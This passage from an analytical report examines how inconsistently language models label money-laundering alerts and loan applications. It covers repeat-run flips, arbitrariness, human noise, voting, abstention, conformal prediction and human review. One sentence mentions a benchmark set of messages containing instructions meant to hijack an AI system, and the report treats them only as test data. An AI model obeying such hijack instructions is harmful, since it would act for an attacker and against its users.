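| 1 | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 893 | 49 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 900 | 67 | 7.0% |

These figures depend on what produces the 20% pass rate. If the model always approves the same one in five bad applications and always refuses the rest, the pass rate is also 20%, but resubmitting a refused application achieves nothing. A lender that knows only its average error rate therefore cannot tell how exposed it is to repeat applications.

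Lenders faced a version of this problem before they had language models. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications that a rating model scored using only recorded facts and figures. They found that loan officers, who had incentives to bring in more loans, repeatedly rescored applications to move them over the cut-off, and that loans scored more times were more likely to default. The researchers took this as a sign that officers were manipulating the information they entered. With a language model that classifies the same application inconsistently, an officer could get a different result without changing anything.

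In alert review, repetition harms honest customers because a single escalation is enough to start an investigation. An honest customer who triggers three alerts, each with an independent 20% chance of escalation, has a 49% chance of facing at least one investigation. Repetition also helps the bank, because a launderer with the same three alerts is just as likely to be investigated.

### Is it wrong to treat like cases differently?

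The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by a lender or an employer does not in itself wrong the person it affects. They call a decision arbitrary when the method behind it serves the decider's own aims badly. A lender that turns away good borrowers because its method is poor loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to make money efficiently. It would wrong an applicant by breaking a promise about its criteria or discriminating by race, but the wrong would then lie in the broken promise or the discrimination rather than in the arbitrariness.

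One argument about treating like cases alike is that two people are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as finding borrowers who will repay. On this view, a method that accepts one creditworthy applicant and refuses another is just worse at that purpose than it could be.

Flips are harder to excuse in this way because the file has not changed, so nobody can justify the two labels by pointing to a relevant difference. Creel and Hellman assume that an algorithm gives the same result for the same inputs, but a language model may not. The best defence would be that the bank is in effect holding a lottery among doubtful cases. Creel and Hellman note that people often consider lotteries fair, and a bank with time for only 1,240 investigations could reasonably choose the last few hundred at random from equally doubtful alerts. A lottery that the bank did not intend to hold and does not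 know about is harder to defend.

Their argument also applies mainly to firms pursuing their own interests. A bank that judges an alert is carrying out a legal duty for the public's benefit, and an investment adviser is supposed to serve the client. An arbitrary method here fails the public or the client, so the demand to treat like cases alike has more force than it does in ordinary lending.

Even so, a risk classifier has to distinguish between different levels of risk as well as treat similar cases consistently. Nielson (2021) describes a global field experiment that tested how banks and other firms responded to requests for anonymous access to the financial system. Banks were surprisingly insensitive to risk when opening accounts. The study attributes this to organisational scripts, the standard patterns that staff follow when they assess and answer requests. Such scripts can make a bank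 more consistent and still leave it treating a risky customer much like a safe one.

### Reasons that fit either label

Suppose the model escalates the café owner's file and writes that five deposits just below $10,000 suggest an attempt to avoid a report. On a second run, it dismisses the file and writes that the amounts match the takings she told the bank to expect. Both rationales may cite the file correctly, but neither explains why the bank acted on one and not the other, because that depended on a random draw or a rounding difference.

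How much this matters depends on the kind of explanation the firm owes. A firm can often defend a decision by showing that it was reasonable on the evidence, without showing that every alternative was unreasonable. US examiners apply a similar standard to alert work. A model that escalates a file on sound grounds could meet that standard even if it might also have dismissed the file, so the third premise is too strong.

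In lending, the borrower also needs a reason for the decision. Creel and Hellman point out that reasons can help a borrower correct false data or improve her chances next time, and some borrowers have a legal right to them. But a reason can mislead her if the decision came from a model that classifies the same application differently from one run to the next. If a lender tells her that her debts are too high, she may spend a year paying them off when resubmitting the same application the next day might have been enough.

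### The same model at every lender

A perfectly consistent model would always give the same answer to the same case, but its decisions could still be arbitrary. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied conventional statistical classifiers, which have this consistency. They trained 100 of them by the same method on different random samples from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will commit another crime. All 100 gave one person the same label, but they split evenly on another person, whose label would depend on which of the 100 an agency used.

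"Self-consistency" is the share of pairs of classifiers that agree on a person. It is the same measure as P_i in Fleiss' kappa, with classifiers in place of repeated runs. With a more complex kind of classifier, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were at about 0.5, which is equivalent to a coin toss. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so an audit of those gaps alone would have missed this inconsistency. Predictions can also be more arbitrary for some groups than for others. In the Old Adult data set, they were more arbitrary for men than for women. The difference between ethnic groups in New York mortgage data from 2017 was smaller.

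A lender that adopted one of these classifiers and ran it twice would find no flips. Creel and Hellman think the serious problem begins when many firms adopt the same one. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so almost everyone can get a loan somewhere. If all five use the same perfectly consistent model, they all refuse the same 100 people. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both situations, so no lender could tell the difference from its own records.

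Creel and Hellman object to this because it shuts people out of an important part of life. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification. An arbitrary decision has none, and even a rational decision may not have a good enough one. They doubt that having several suppliers would solve the problem, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Instead, they suggest randomly choosing a model for each decision from several that perform about equally well.

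This complicates the argument against delegation, because inconsistency can protect people whom a consistent model would exclude. If a wrongly refused borrower had an independent 50% chance of approval at each of the five lenders, she would have a 97% chance of at least one approval. The same randomness helps bad applicants, as the repeated applications showed. Creel and Hellman's proposal shares that drawback, but it ensures that each approval comes from a model the lender has found to perform well. They consider even randomness within a single model better than using one fixed model everywhere.

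In anti-money-laundering work, one bank's suspicion can affect a customer's dealings with other banks even if the banks don't share a model. The UK's Law Commission (2019) describes a barrister whose bank froze his personal and business accounts at Christmas, leaving him with £20 in cash. He got an urgent court order to regain access, but the bank then closed the accounts, and he reported great difficulty opening new ones at another bank. If both banks had used the same model, it could also have flagged him as suspicious at both.

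### How consistent professionals are

Defenders of delegation reply that people are inconsistent too. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman describes the experiment at an insurance company that started his interest in the subject. The company constructed realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and about 50 specialists read each case and put a dollar value on it. The researchers then took pairs of specialists and computed

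noise = (difference between the two values) / (average of the two values).

The median difference among the underwriters, who set the price of insurance, was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Among claims adjusters deciding how much to pay on identical claims, it was 43%. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise*, also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%.

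A difference of 55% means, for example, that one underwriter asks $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same policy. *Our big problem*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, gives these figures and reports Kahneman's view that such errors do not balance out. The low price may bring in unprofitable business, and the high one may drive the customer to a competitor. This also happens outside experiments. *Noise*, a 2016 article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that predates the book of the same title, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes.

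Anti-money-laundering specialists may agree even less. In *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023) gave 80 bank experts, with an average of 6.7 years' experience in the field, descriptions of the same 12 customers. The descriptions came from real cases, six of which had ended in a money-laundering conviction. The experts answered yes or no to whether each customer showed suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction. They were right 50.1% of the time, compared with 51.2% for 75 people from business schools who had no experience of the work.

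The study reports what share of the experts was right about each customer, which is enough to calculate how often they agreed. Two randomly chosen experts would give the same answer about 56% of the time. Since the experts suspected about two thirds of the customers, chance would produce agreement of about 55%, so Fleiss' kappa is only about 0.03. They suspected 66% of customers whether or not the case had ended in a conviction.

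This test probably understates how well the experts perform at work. A conviction requires far stronger evidence than a suspicion, so an expert could be right to suspect someone a court did not convict. The participants also came from several countries and had only short descriptions. Investigators at one bank, with a shared policy and access to the full records, would presumably agree more often.

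The reports that firms file in practice are also inconsistent. The Law Commission examined 563 reports in which firms had asked the authorities for consent to proceed with a transaction. Judging by what the firms had written, 482 reports (86%) met the legal test of suspicion, and the daily share ranged from 78% to 89%. In one case, an investigator at a large bank reviewed an automated alert and closed it as not suspicious. A second investigator then reported it but gave no identifiable reason beyond the alert itself.

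Bank supervisors also disagree with one another. *Weighted Noise*, which uses confidential data on the ratings that US examiners give banks, finds that examiners treat even relatively objective issues as matters of judgement and give disproportionate weight to the more subjective ones.

### Whether human inconsistency does less harm

These findings undermine the fourth premise, because a rule against inconsistent deciders would leave nobody to judge an alert. They do not establish that models are better than investigators, since none of the studies gave both the same alerts. The closest comparison is Wang and Wang's, which used financial news rather than alerts.

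Critics can still argue that human inconsistency does less harm because the errors are spread across many investigators. Their habits differ, so a customer who is unlucky with one may do better with the next. A single model applies the same tendencies to every customer, so outcomes depend heavily on which model the bank chooses, as in Huyut's sanctions test.

But people can also make the same errors as each other. In Ogbeide and colleagues' study, most of the 80 experts gave the wrong answer, by the study's standard, on each of the six customers whose cases had not ended in a conviction, so a majority vote would have been wrong about all six. Incentives can also push people towards the same error. The Law Commission found that the risk of personal criminal liability over reporting decisions contributes to defensive reporting by UK staff.

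Another difference is that a manager can question an investigator and hold them responsible. A model can produce an explanation of an earlier answer, but responsibility for that answer falls on the people who chose to rely on the model. Questioning someone does not guarantee a good answer, though, as the second investigator's unexplained report shows. Models are also easier to test. A bank can submit the same file 100 times without the model remembering its earlier answers, which is impossible with an investigator. The bank can also measure the inconsistency without knowing the right answer, as Collins notes in a blog post about noise.

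The objection about scale is harder to answer. If 50 investigators share the 10,000 alerts equally, a careless one can mishandle at most 200, but a fault in the model or its settings can affect all 10,000. A correction would also apply to every case at once, but someone has to notice the fault first, and the rerun example shows that it may be hard to detect from the totals.

### Borderline and clear cases

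Inconsistency is a much better reason to keep borderline cases from a model than clear ones. Most flips occur in borderline cases. Predictions there are hard to defend because they depend so heavily on chance, and they are also more likely to be wrong. In the Old Adult data, Cooper and colleagues set aside everyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning more than about 15% of the classifiers disagreed with the majority. The error rate was close to 40% for these people and 8% for the rest.

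If a model would dismiss the same alert 999 times in 1,000, inconsistency is a weak objection to delegating that decision, because customers with identical files would almost always get the same treatment. Anyone who still opposes delegating it needs a different reason, such as evidence that the model is wrong.

A stable label may well be wrong, because it does not prove that the case is clear. Wang and Wang's models hardly ever changed their answers, even on sentences that divided the experts. In the rerun example, the model makes about 1,000 errors, of which about 400 are on the 800 alerts that it labels as if by coin toss. The bank could find those alerts by running the model repeatedly and then give them to investigators, who would correct some of the errors. The other 600 errors are on alerts that get the same label every time, so rerunning the model would not expose them. In 18 of them,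 the model dismisses an alert that deserved a report.

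## Ways to make a model's decisions more stable

A bank can make a model's labels more consistent without having an investigator read every file. It can run the model several times and take the majority label, use scores instead of labels, require the model to support its answer with evidence from the file, or let it decide only the cases where its confidence appears high. It can also keep the model's version and settings unchanged.

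### Voting over repeated runs

To take a vote, the bank sends the same file to the model an odd number of times, k, and acts on whichever of two labels comes back more often. If each run independently returns "escalate" with probability q, the chance that the vote comes out as "escalate" is

P = Σ C(k, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of k.

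If the model escalates the café owner's file 70% of the time, a majority vote of five runs would escalate it 84% of the time (0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, the probabilities that three, four or five runs escalate it). Two single runs would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two five-run votes would agree 73% of the time.

| "Escalate" on one run | In a five-run vote | In a 15-run vote | Two single runs agree | Two five-run votes agree |
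|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 51% | 52% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 58% | 73% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 82% | 98% |

Voting doesn't help when the model gives a file each label half the time. It helps very little when the split is 55 to 45, where the bank would need about 160 runs for the vote to return the model's more common label nine times in ten. The formula also doesn't account for which label is right. If the café's takings are honest, a single run wrongly escalates the file 70% of the time, and a five-run vote does so 84% of the time.

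Wang and Wang measured the effect of voting on the central bank's statements, using only sentences that had received more than one label in their 50 runs. For each sentence, they simulated 50 votes, each taking the majority label from several answers drawn at random from those runs. Most of the gain came with the first three to five runs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the most common label's average share rose by about eight percentage points, to 94%. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose by about nine points, to 91%. With five runs per vote, all 50 votes agreed on 65% of the sentences for GPT-3.5-turbo, up from 25% with single runs, and on 55% for GPT-4o-mini, up from none. Using 20 runs per vote raised these shares to about 85% and 78%, but cost four times as much as using five.

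A majority vote needs the most runs on cases where the model is least consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 15 of the comparisons had flip rates of at least 10%. On these, a vote needed 15 runs to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time. On the hardest of them, 50 runs were too few to reach 95%.

### Are votes more accurate?

A more stable label is of little use to a bank if it is wrong more often. Wang and Wang tested this on financial news sentences where the model's runs disagreed but at least three quarters of the human experts agreed. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number between 0 and 1. Voting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.29 to below 0.23. GPT-3.5-turbo was usually wrong on these sentences, so taking the majority answer often discarded its correct ones.

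Both models are old, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority answer from three runs matched human judgements more often than the average single run, for both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain on a task closer to reading a case file. Four models had to decide whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. Each model judged each of 30 cases 12 times with identical requests, and voting over three runs changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points.

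Repeating an identical request also does not remove any bias from the order of the options. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried taking votes across requests arranged in different ways, for example showing one statement or all 17. The gains were 0.2 to 1.1 points on the first 30 cases, but on 93 further contracts the changes were between −1.0 and +0.4 points. All of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

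A bank can estimate what voting would gain before it pays for the extra runs. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two runs on a set of cases with known answers are enough to set limits. If μ is the accuracy of a single run and ν is the share of cases that both runs get right, the accuracy of a three-run vote must lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν² / μ.

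In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the model labels 800 as if by coin toss and gets another 600 wrong every time. On average, two runs would both be right on 8,800 alerts, disagree on 400 and both be wrong on 800. So μ, the accuracy of a single run, is 0.90, and ν, the share of alerts that two runs both get right, is 0.88. The accuracy of a three-run vote must then lie between 88.8% and 91.9%, so voting can add at most about two percentage points. In this example it would add nothing, because the only labels that change between runs are the coin tosses, and a majority of three coin tosses is still right only half the time.

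Liu also gives a quick test. A three-run vote is certain to raise accuracy if two runs disagree on more than twice as many cases as they both get wrong. The example fails this test, because the runs disagree on only half as many cases as they both get wrong. The test assumes that the runs are independent, which may not hold if the supplier's servers reuse work from an earlier request. A bank with only a few hundred labelled alerts would also have to widen the limits to allow for sampling error.

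### Scores in place of labels

A bank can also have the model estimate the probability that each case is suspicious. It can then investigate the cases with the highest probabilities first, or escalate every case above a threshold. The probability retains information that a label discards, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "escalate" at a threshold of 0.5.

Decisions on cases near the threshold can still change between runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and a customer's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the variation follows a bell curve, a customer whose average score is 0.205 falls below the threshold on 31% of runs. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation and reduces this to 16%. A customer whose average is 0.25 almost never falls below the threshold. Ranking customers has the same weakness near the point where investigators run out of time, and a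 customer's rank also depends on everyone else's scores.

The choice of threshold can matter more than this variation. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial decision model Jev on 37 public data sets. On a small set of messages, some containing instructions meant to hijack an AI system, Jev ranked the malicious messages above the harmless ones almost perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of the malicious ones. On a set of unfair clauses in online contracts, choosing thresholds using 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. A bank that uses scores therefore still needs some labelled cases of its own to set the threshold.

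### JevRisk

In *JevRisk*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a scoring system for this kind of work. Ordinary code first checks for warning signs that regulators publish, including eight for money laundering based on guidance from Canada's financial intelligence agency. One is two or more cash deposits of at least $9,000 but below $10,000, so the café owner's five deposits of $9,500 would trigger it. Where the guidance gives no figure, as with "frequent" cash deposits, the code flags customers at or above the 95th percentile, which was 11 deposits. The case file lists each sign with its definition, whether it is present, and the number used to decide.

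Jev then reads the file, together with the customer's profile and a summary of the account's activity, and answers two yes/no questions in one call. The first is whether the customer's occupation in itself makes them a high risk, and the second is whether the customer is a high risk. The score is the product of the two probabilities:

r = p(occupation) × p(customer).

Only the second step can vary between runs, because the code always computes the same warning signs from the same records.

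A similar system for loans scores applicants on their risk of difficulty repaying. *JevRisk* compares two real applicants who each had one warning sign, a history of late payment. A labourer with one year in the job had paid five of 19 instalments late. Jev returned 0.36 for the occupation and 0.52 for the applicant, which multiplied to a score of 0.187. A state employee with 13 years in the job had paid one of 34 late and scored 0.010. Counting warning signs would have rated the two the same, but only the labourer went on to have payment difficulties.

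The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk customer scores higher than a randomly chosen low-risk one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Yang and colleagues tested the system on synthetic customers supplied by the Canadian bank Scotiabank and on real loans from two lenders, Home Credit and Lending Club. They compared it with models trained on different numbers of labelled customers. These included logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, and TabPFN, a recent model designed to learn from small tables of data.

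| Method | Labelled customers used | Synthetic bank data | Home Credit | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of warning signs | None | 0.830 | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| JevRisk | None | 0.923 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.843 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| TabPFN | 300 | 0.905 | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.895 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 0.923 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
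| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.927 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| TabPFN | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| Logistic regression | All available | 0.949 | 0.714 | 0.681 |

JevRisk does about as well as models trained on roughly 1,000 labelled customers, and on Lending Club's loans it does about as well as models trained on 3,000. An established lender has far more labels than that and would rank its applicants better with a conventional model. On the Lending Club loans, JevRisk's AUC is 0.628, which means it ranks a good applicant above a bad one only about 63% of the time.

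The AUC also overstates how useful JevRisk is on the synthetic bank data, because it measures the whole ranking and investigators see only the top. Out of 10,000 such customers, about 282 would be high-risk. Based on figures in the paper's appendix, investigators who reviewed the top 500 would find about 106 of those 282 if customers were ranked by the count of warning signs, 139 if ranked by JevRisk, and 179 if ranked by TabPFN trained on 1,000 labels. With 300 labels, TabPFN would find about 153.

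Both parts of the design contribute. On the synthetic data, the AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.897 when the researchers used only the question about the customer, and to 0.911 when they removed the warning signs and the facts behind them. On Home Credit, Jev scored 0.604 when it read the raw credit records and 0.628 when code summarised them first.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a repeat-run test. In the closest check, the researchers recomputed the percentile thresholds from random groups of 1,000 customers. The new thresholds typically changed the warning signs of 274 of the 4,000 test customers, but the AUC stayed between 0.921 and 0.925. This shows that the ranking as a whole is robust, but not how far individual customers moved within it. The researchers reran Jev only on the customers whose warning signs had changed.

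Evidence on an earlier version of Jev suggests that few labels would change. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 early papers on Jev and similar models. In one, 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat, and in another, at most 1.33% of 300 labels did. Scores can be less stable than labels. The review also reports that Jev's probabilities came in steps of 0.01, with a minimum of 0.01. If the newer version in JevRisk also rounds this way, a change from 0.02 to 0.01 in either answer would halve a customer's score. A customer with such a low score would probably stay far from the top of the list, but might move a long way within it.

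Yang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The labels in the synthetic data are the bank's own risk ratings rather than confirmed laundering, and the transactions have no dates, so the code cannot check how quickly money moved. The Lending Club data contain only approved loans. The researchers left out the external credit scores that lenders normally use, and they did not test for bias, although the occupation question could act as a proxy for gender or ethnicity. An expert has to write the questions, and the wording can change what Jev weighs. *TypedBench* (2026) cites an independent test in which rewording a question shifted accuracy by 33 percentage points. JevRisk is meant only to rank customers for review, and an analyst decides whether to monitor someone more closely or decline a loan.

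### Tying the answer to evidence

Requiring the model to support its label with items from the file addresses a different source of error. Torres and colleagues built an alert-sorting system with this requirement, in which the model must also list contradicting and missing evidence separately. A program then checks that each cited item exists and that amounts and dates match the file. If any check fails, the program returns the errors to the model for a corrected answer.

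The model may correctly cite a fact that had no influence on its label. The system therefore also runs counterfactual checks, changing a fact to see whether the answer changes. If the model cited five deposits just below $10,000 as its reason for escalating the café owner's file, the system might remove that pattern and run the file again. The label should then change, or the rationale should at least stop relying on the deposits. A separate rules program or a small scoring model determines whether changing the fact should have affected the answer.

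| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 for "escalate" | Citations that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 62% |
| Network model trained on labelled alerts | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – |
| Language model with evidence and citation checks | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 96% |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 98% |

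The full system caught slightly fewer of the suspicious alerts than the rules did, but about half of its escalations were correct, compared with fewer than a fifth of the rules' escalations. Its rate of wrong figures and dates was 3%, down from 11% for the language model alone. Most of the improvement came with the evidence file, and the counterfactual checks added only 0.03 to the F1 score. The language model alone saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions, without policy documents or similar past cases, so much of the gain may be due to the extra information rather than the requirement to cite it.

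Even with the checks, the system responded properly only 76% of the time when the researchers removed a critical piece of evidence.

All of these results come from artificial data. The main set contains 20,000 alerts generated by a statistical model trained on confidential records from a bank, Spar Nord. A simulator produced further transactions with known laundering schemes. These sources label alerts only as suspicious or normal, so the researchers created the middle category, "monitor", themselves. They do not name the language models they used, and no investigators reviewed the rationales.

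It is not known whether the method makes labels more stable. Torres and colleagues define stability as the share of labels that stay the same after irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, but they report no result for it. Giving the model a fixed set of evidence removes one cause of label changes, because the model no longer selects what to read. But the wording and the label can vary again with each correction. The extra model calls also take time and money, so the researchers suggest using the full process only for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. Alerts wrongly rated safe in an initial screening would then not go through it.

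### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

The bank can also use the model's decision only when its confidence appears high, an approach known as abstention. In one version, the bank runs the model three times on each case, accepts the label if all three runs agree, and otherwise sends the case to an investigator.

Some inconsistent cases still get through, because three coin tosses come out the same a quarter of the time. In the example of 10,000 alerts, about 600 of the 800 coin-toss alerts would go to investigators, and 200 would get the same label all three times by chance. With five runs, about 750 would go to investigators and 50 would get through. The model would then decide 9,250 alerts and be right on about 93% of them, compared with 90% if it decided all 10,000. Nearly all of its remaining errors would be the 600 alerts it gets wrong on every run.

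This use of repeated runs can raise accuracy much more than voting does. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares the two for AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Majority voting over three runs raised accuracy by no more than two percentage points. An agent that takes a wrong step early often reaches the same wrong answer each time, which a vote cannot correct. Accepting only unanimous answers raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the models gave unanimous answers on only 54% to 62% of the questions. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 alerts would still need people to read about 4,000 of them.

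Alternatively, the bank can refer cases on which the model's reported confidence falls below a threshold, which takes only one run. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for choices among several options were well calibrated and useful for this purpose. The bank must decide how many cases its staff can read, and it must check the calibration on alerts that were not used to set the threshold. Tang and Zheng report that confidence was least informative on examples designed to be difficult, which is a concern in anti-money-laundering work because launderers try to make their transactions look ordinary. Some firms might prefer to refer uncertain cases to a stronger model, which is cheaper than a person, but Tang and Zheng warn that it may repeat the first model's confident errors.

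### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the referral rule so that the error rate stays below a limit. The bank picks the limit, α, and collects n past cases with known labels that it did not use to build or tune the system. For each case it computes

s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct label),

which is high when the model was confidently wrong. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its cut-off t. For a new case, it keeps every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − t.

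Suppose the bank has 999 past alerts and sets α at 10%. The cut-off is then the 900th value. If that value is 0.80, the bank keeps every label with a probability of at least 20%. For the café owner's file, with "escalate" at 55% and "dismiss" at 45%, the bank keeps both labels and sends the file to an investigator. For a file with "dismiss" at 99%, it keeps only that label, and the model can decide the case.

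The method guarantees that the kept labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, however bad the model's probabilities are. With a poor model, the bank keeps both labels more often and refers more cases. The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture and their order carries no information. This assumption fails if launderers change their methods, and may fail if the bank changes its prompt or the supplier changes the model.

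The 90% is also an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when suspicious cases are rare. A system that kept only "dismiss" for every alert, like the earlier program that dismisses them all, would meet the target but catch nobody. The bank can avoid this by computing a separate cut-off for each label. It can then guarantee that, on average, at least 90% of the alerts that deserve a report will keep "escalate" as an option, so the model by itself dismisses at most 10% of them. This requires enough confirmed examples of such alerts, which are scarce, and any mistakes in the investigators' past decisions will carry over into the guarantee.

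The guarantee covers the whole stream of cases, so the error rate among those the model decides by itself can be higher than 10%. A case whose second label has a probability close to 1 − t may go to an investigator on one run and not on the next.

### Fixed versions and repeatable serving

Fixing the model version protects the bank from changes its supplier makes without notice. Requesting a model by name may not be enough to fix its version. In the experiments behind *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026), requests to Jev returned the name of a dated version, while requests to GPT-4.1-mini returned a general name that does not guarantee the same underlying model. Deußer and colleagues requested one version of Jev throughout and published all 346,009 responses, so anyone can check whether a later version answers the same requests differently. A bank could run the same check on a few thousand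 of its own past alerts. It could also run an open model itself. With Clef-Flash, an open decision model, JevRisk reached an AUC of 0.921 on the synthetic bank data, almost matching Jev.

A fixed version of a model still gives varying answers unless the bank also controls the sampling, the arithmetic and the order of any search results. Khatchadourian and Franco fixed that order by sorting passages from companies' annual filings by relevance, breaking ties by the importance of the section and by identification numbers. They also recorded the model, settings and document versions for every run so that someone could repeat it months later.

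Switching off a model's random choice of words can make its decisions repeatable but less accurate, as it did in *Rating Roulette*. Repeatability can also hide uncertainty. If "escalate" has a probability of 55% and the model returns only a label, a deterministic system will escalate the file every time, and the bank will not learn that the decision was close. Repeated runs of the same prompt will always agree, so taking a majority vote or referring files on which the runs disagree will no longer help. A bank that wants both repeatable decisions and a warning about doubtful cases should therefore record the probability, or vary the order and wording of the prompt in a fixed way.

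### Stable wrong answers

The contract study shows that a model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked. Zhang and colleagues had each model judge each of the 93 further contracts 12 times, using four arrangements of the request. Jev gave the same label all 12 times on 84 contracts, and 17 of those labels were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 76 contracts, but only six of those labels were wrong. A bank that chose between them by consistency alone would pick the less accurate model.

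These 17 contracts accounted for about 74% of Jev's wrong answers on that set. In 13 of them, the contract did not address the statement, but Jev answered every time that it supported or contradicted it. Taking a vote would have confirmed all 17 wrong labels, referring disagreements would have missed them, and keeping to a fixed version of the model would have kept repeating them.

Citation checks can catch an error the model repeats if the error rests on an invented document or a wrong amount. They help much less when the model cites the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, it might always label five deposits of $9,500 as normal for a café. Conformal prediction limits how often such errors occur on average, but it does not identify which cases are wrong. To find those cases, the bank has to compare the model's most confident labels with judgements made independently of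 it.

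## What human review corrects and what it misses

A label that is wrong on every run needs a second opinion from outside the model. Firms usually get one through human review, in which a person examines the model's output and can change it. The reviewer may know things that are not in the file. A branch manager, for example, might know that a street market doubled the café owner's takings for a fortnight. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives similar examples, such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship, and recommends that a loan officer or risk manager have the final say on bank loans.

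Review also makes a particular person answerable for the decision, and it can stop a mistake before it takes effect. That matters most when the harm is hard to reverse, as it was for the barrister whose bank left him with £20 over Christmas. But review can correct a mistake only if the case reaches a reviewer who recognises the mistake.

### Which files a person reads

A bank can have someone approve every label, review only the alerts the model escalates, review only the alerts whose labels seem uncertain, or supervise the system as a whole without reading each case. The table applies these options to the earlier example, where the model labels 10,000 alerts with 970 false alarms and 30 misses. The figures for the third option are based on the bank running the model five times on each alert and sending a reviewer every alert whose label changes between runs.

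| Form of review | Files a person reads | False alarms within reach | Misses within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | 970 | 30 |
| Escalated cases only | 1,240 | 970 | 0 |
| Uncertain cases only | About 750 | About 364 | About 11 |
| Supervision of the whole stream | None routinely | None directly | None directly |

Reviewing only the escalated alerts corrects none of the 30 misses and can add to them. If investigators are right about 90% of the escalated alerts, they will clear 873 false alarms but also wrongly dismiss 27 alerts that deserved a report. The share of remaining escalated alerts that deserve a report rises from 22% to 71%, but the number of misses rises from 30 to 57.

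Reviewers who see only the uncertain alerts cannot catch about 19 of the misses, nearly all of them on alerts that the model dismisses every time. Reviewers can also make an uncertain case worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who overrules a model's uncertain but favourable prediction and refuses the loan, which may harm applicants from protected groups more than using the model alone would. Some lenders can recognise when a model is uncertain only because it has little data on people like the applicant, and they outperform it, but nobody has a reliable way to identify these lenders in advance.

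A supervisor who watches the whole stream can pause the system when a fault is obvious, such as when cut-off files leave most alerts without a verdict. Subtler faults are harder to see because many labels can change while the totals barely move, as in the rerun example.

Every error reaches a human reviewer only if every case requires human approval. Even then, only one in 292 dismissed files was wrongly dismissed, so a reviewer may approve dismissals for days without seeing one.

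### Deferring to the machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. An investigator might report the café owner because the model suggested it, or approve the dismissal of a real launderer's case because the model flagged nothing.

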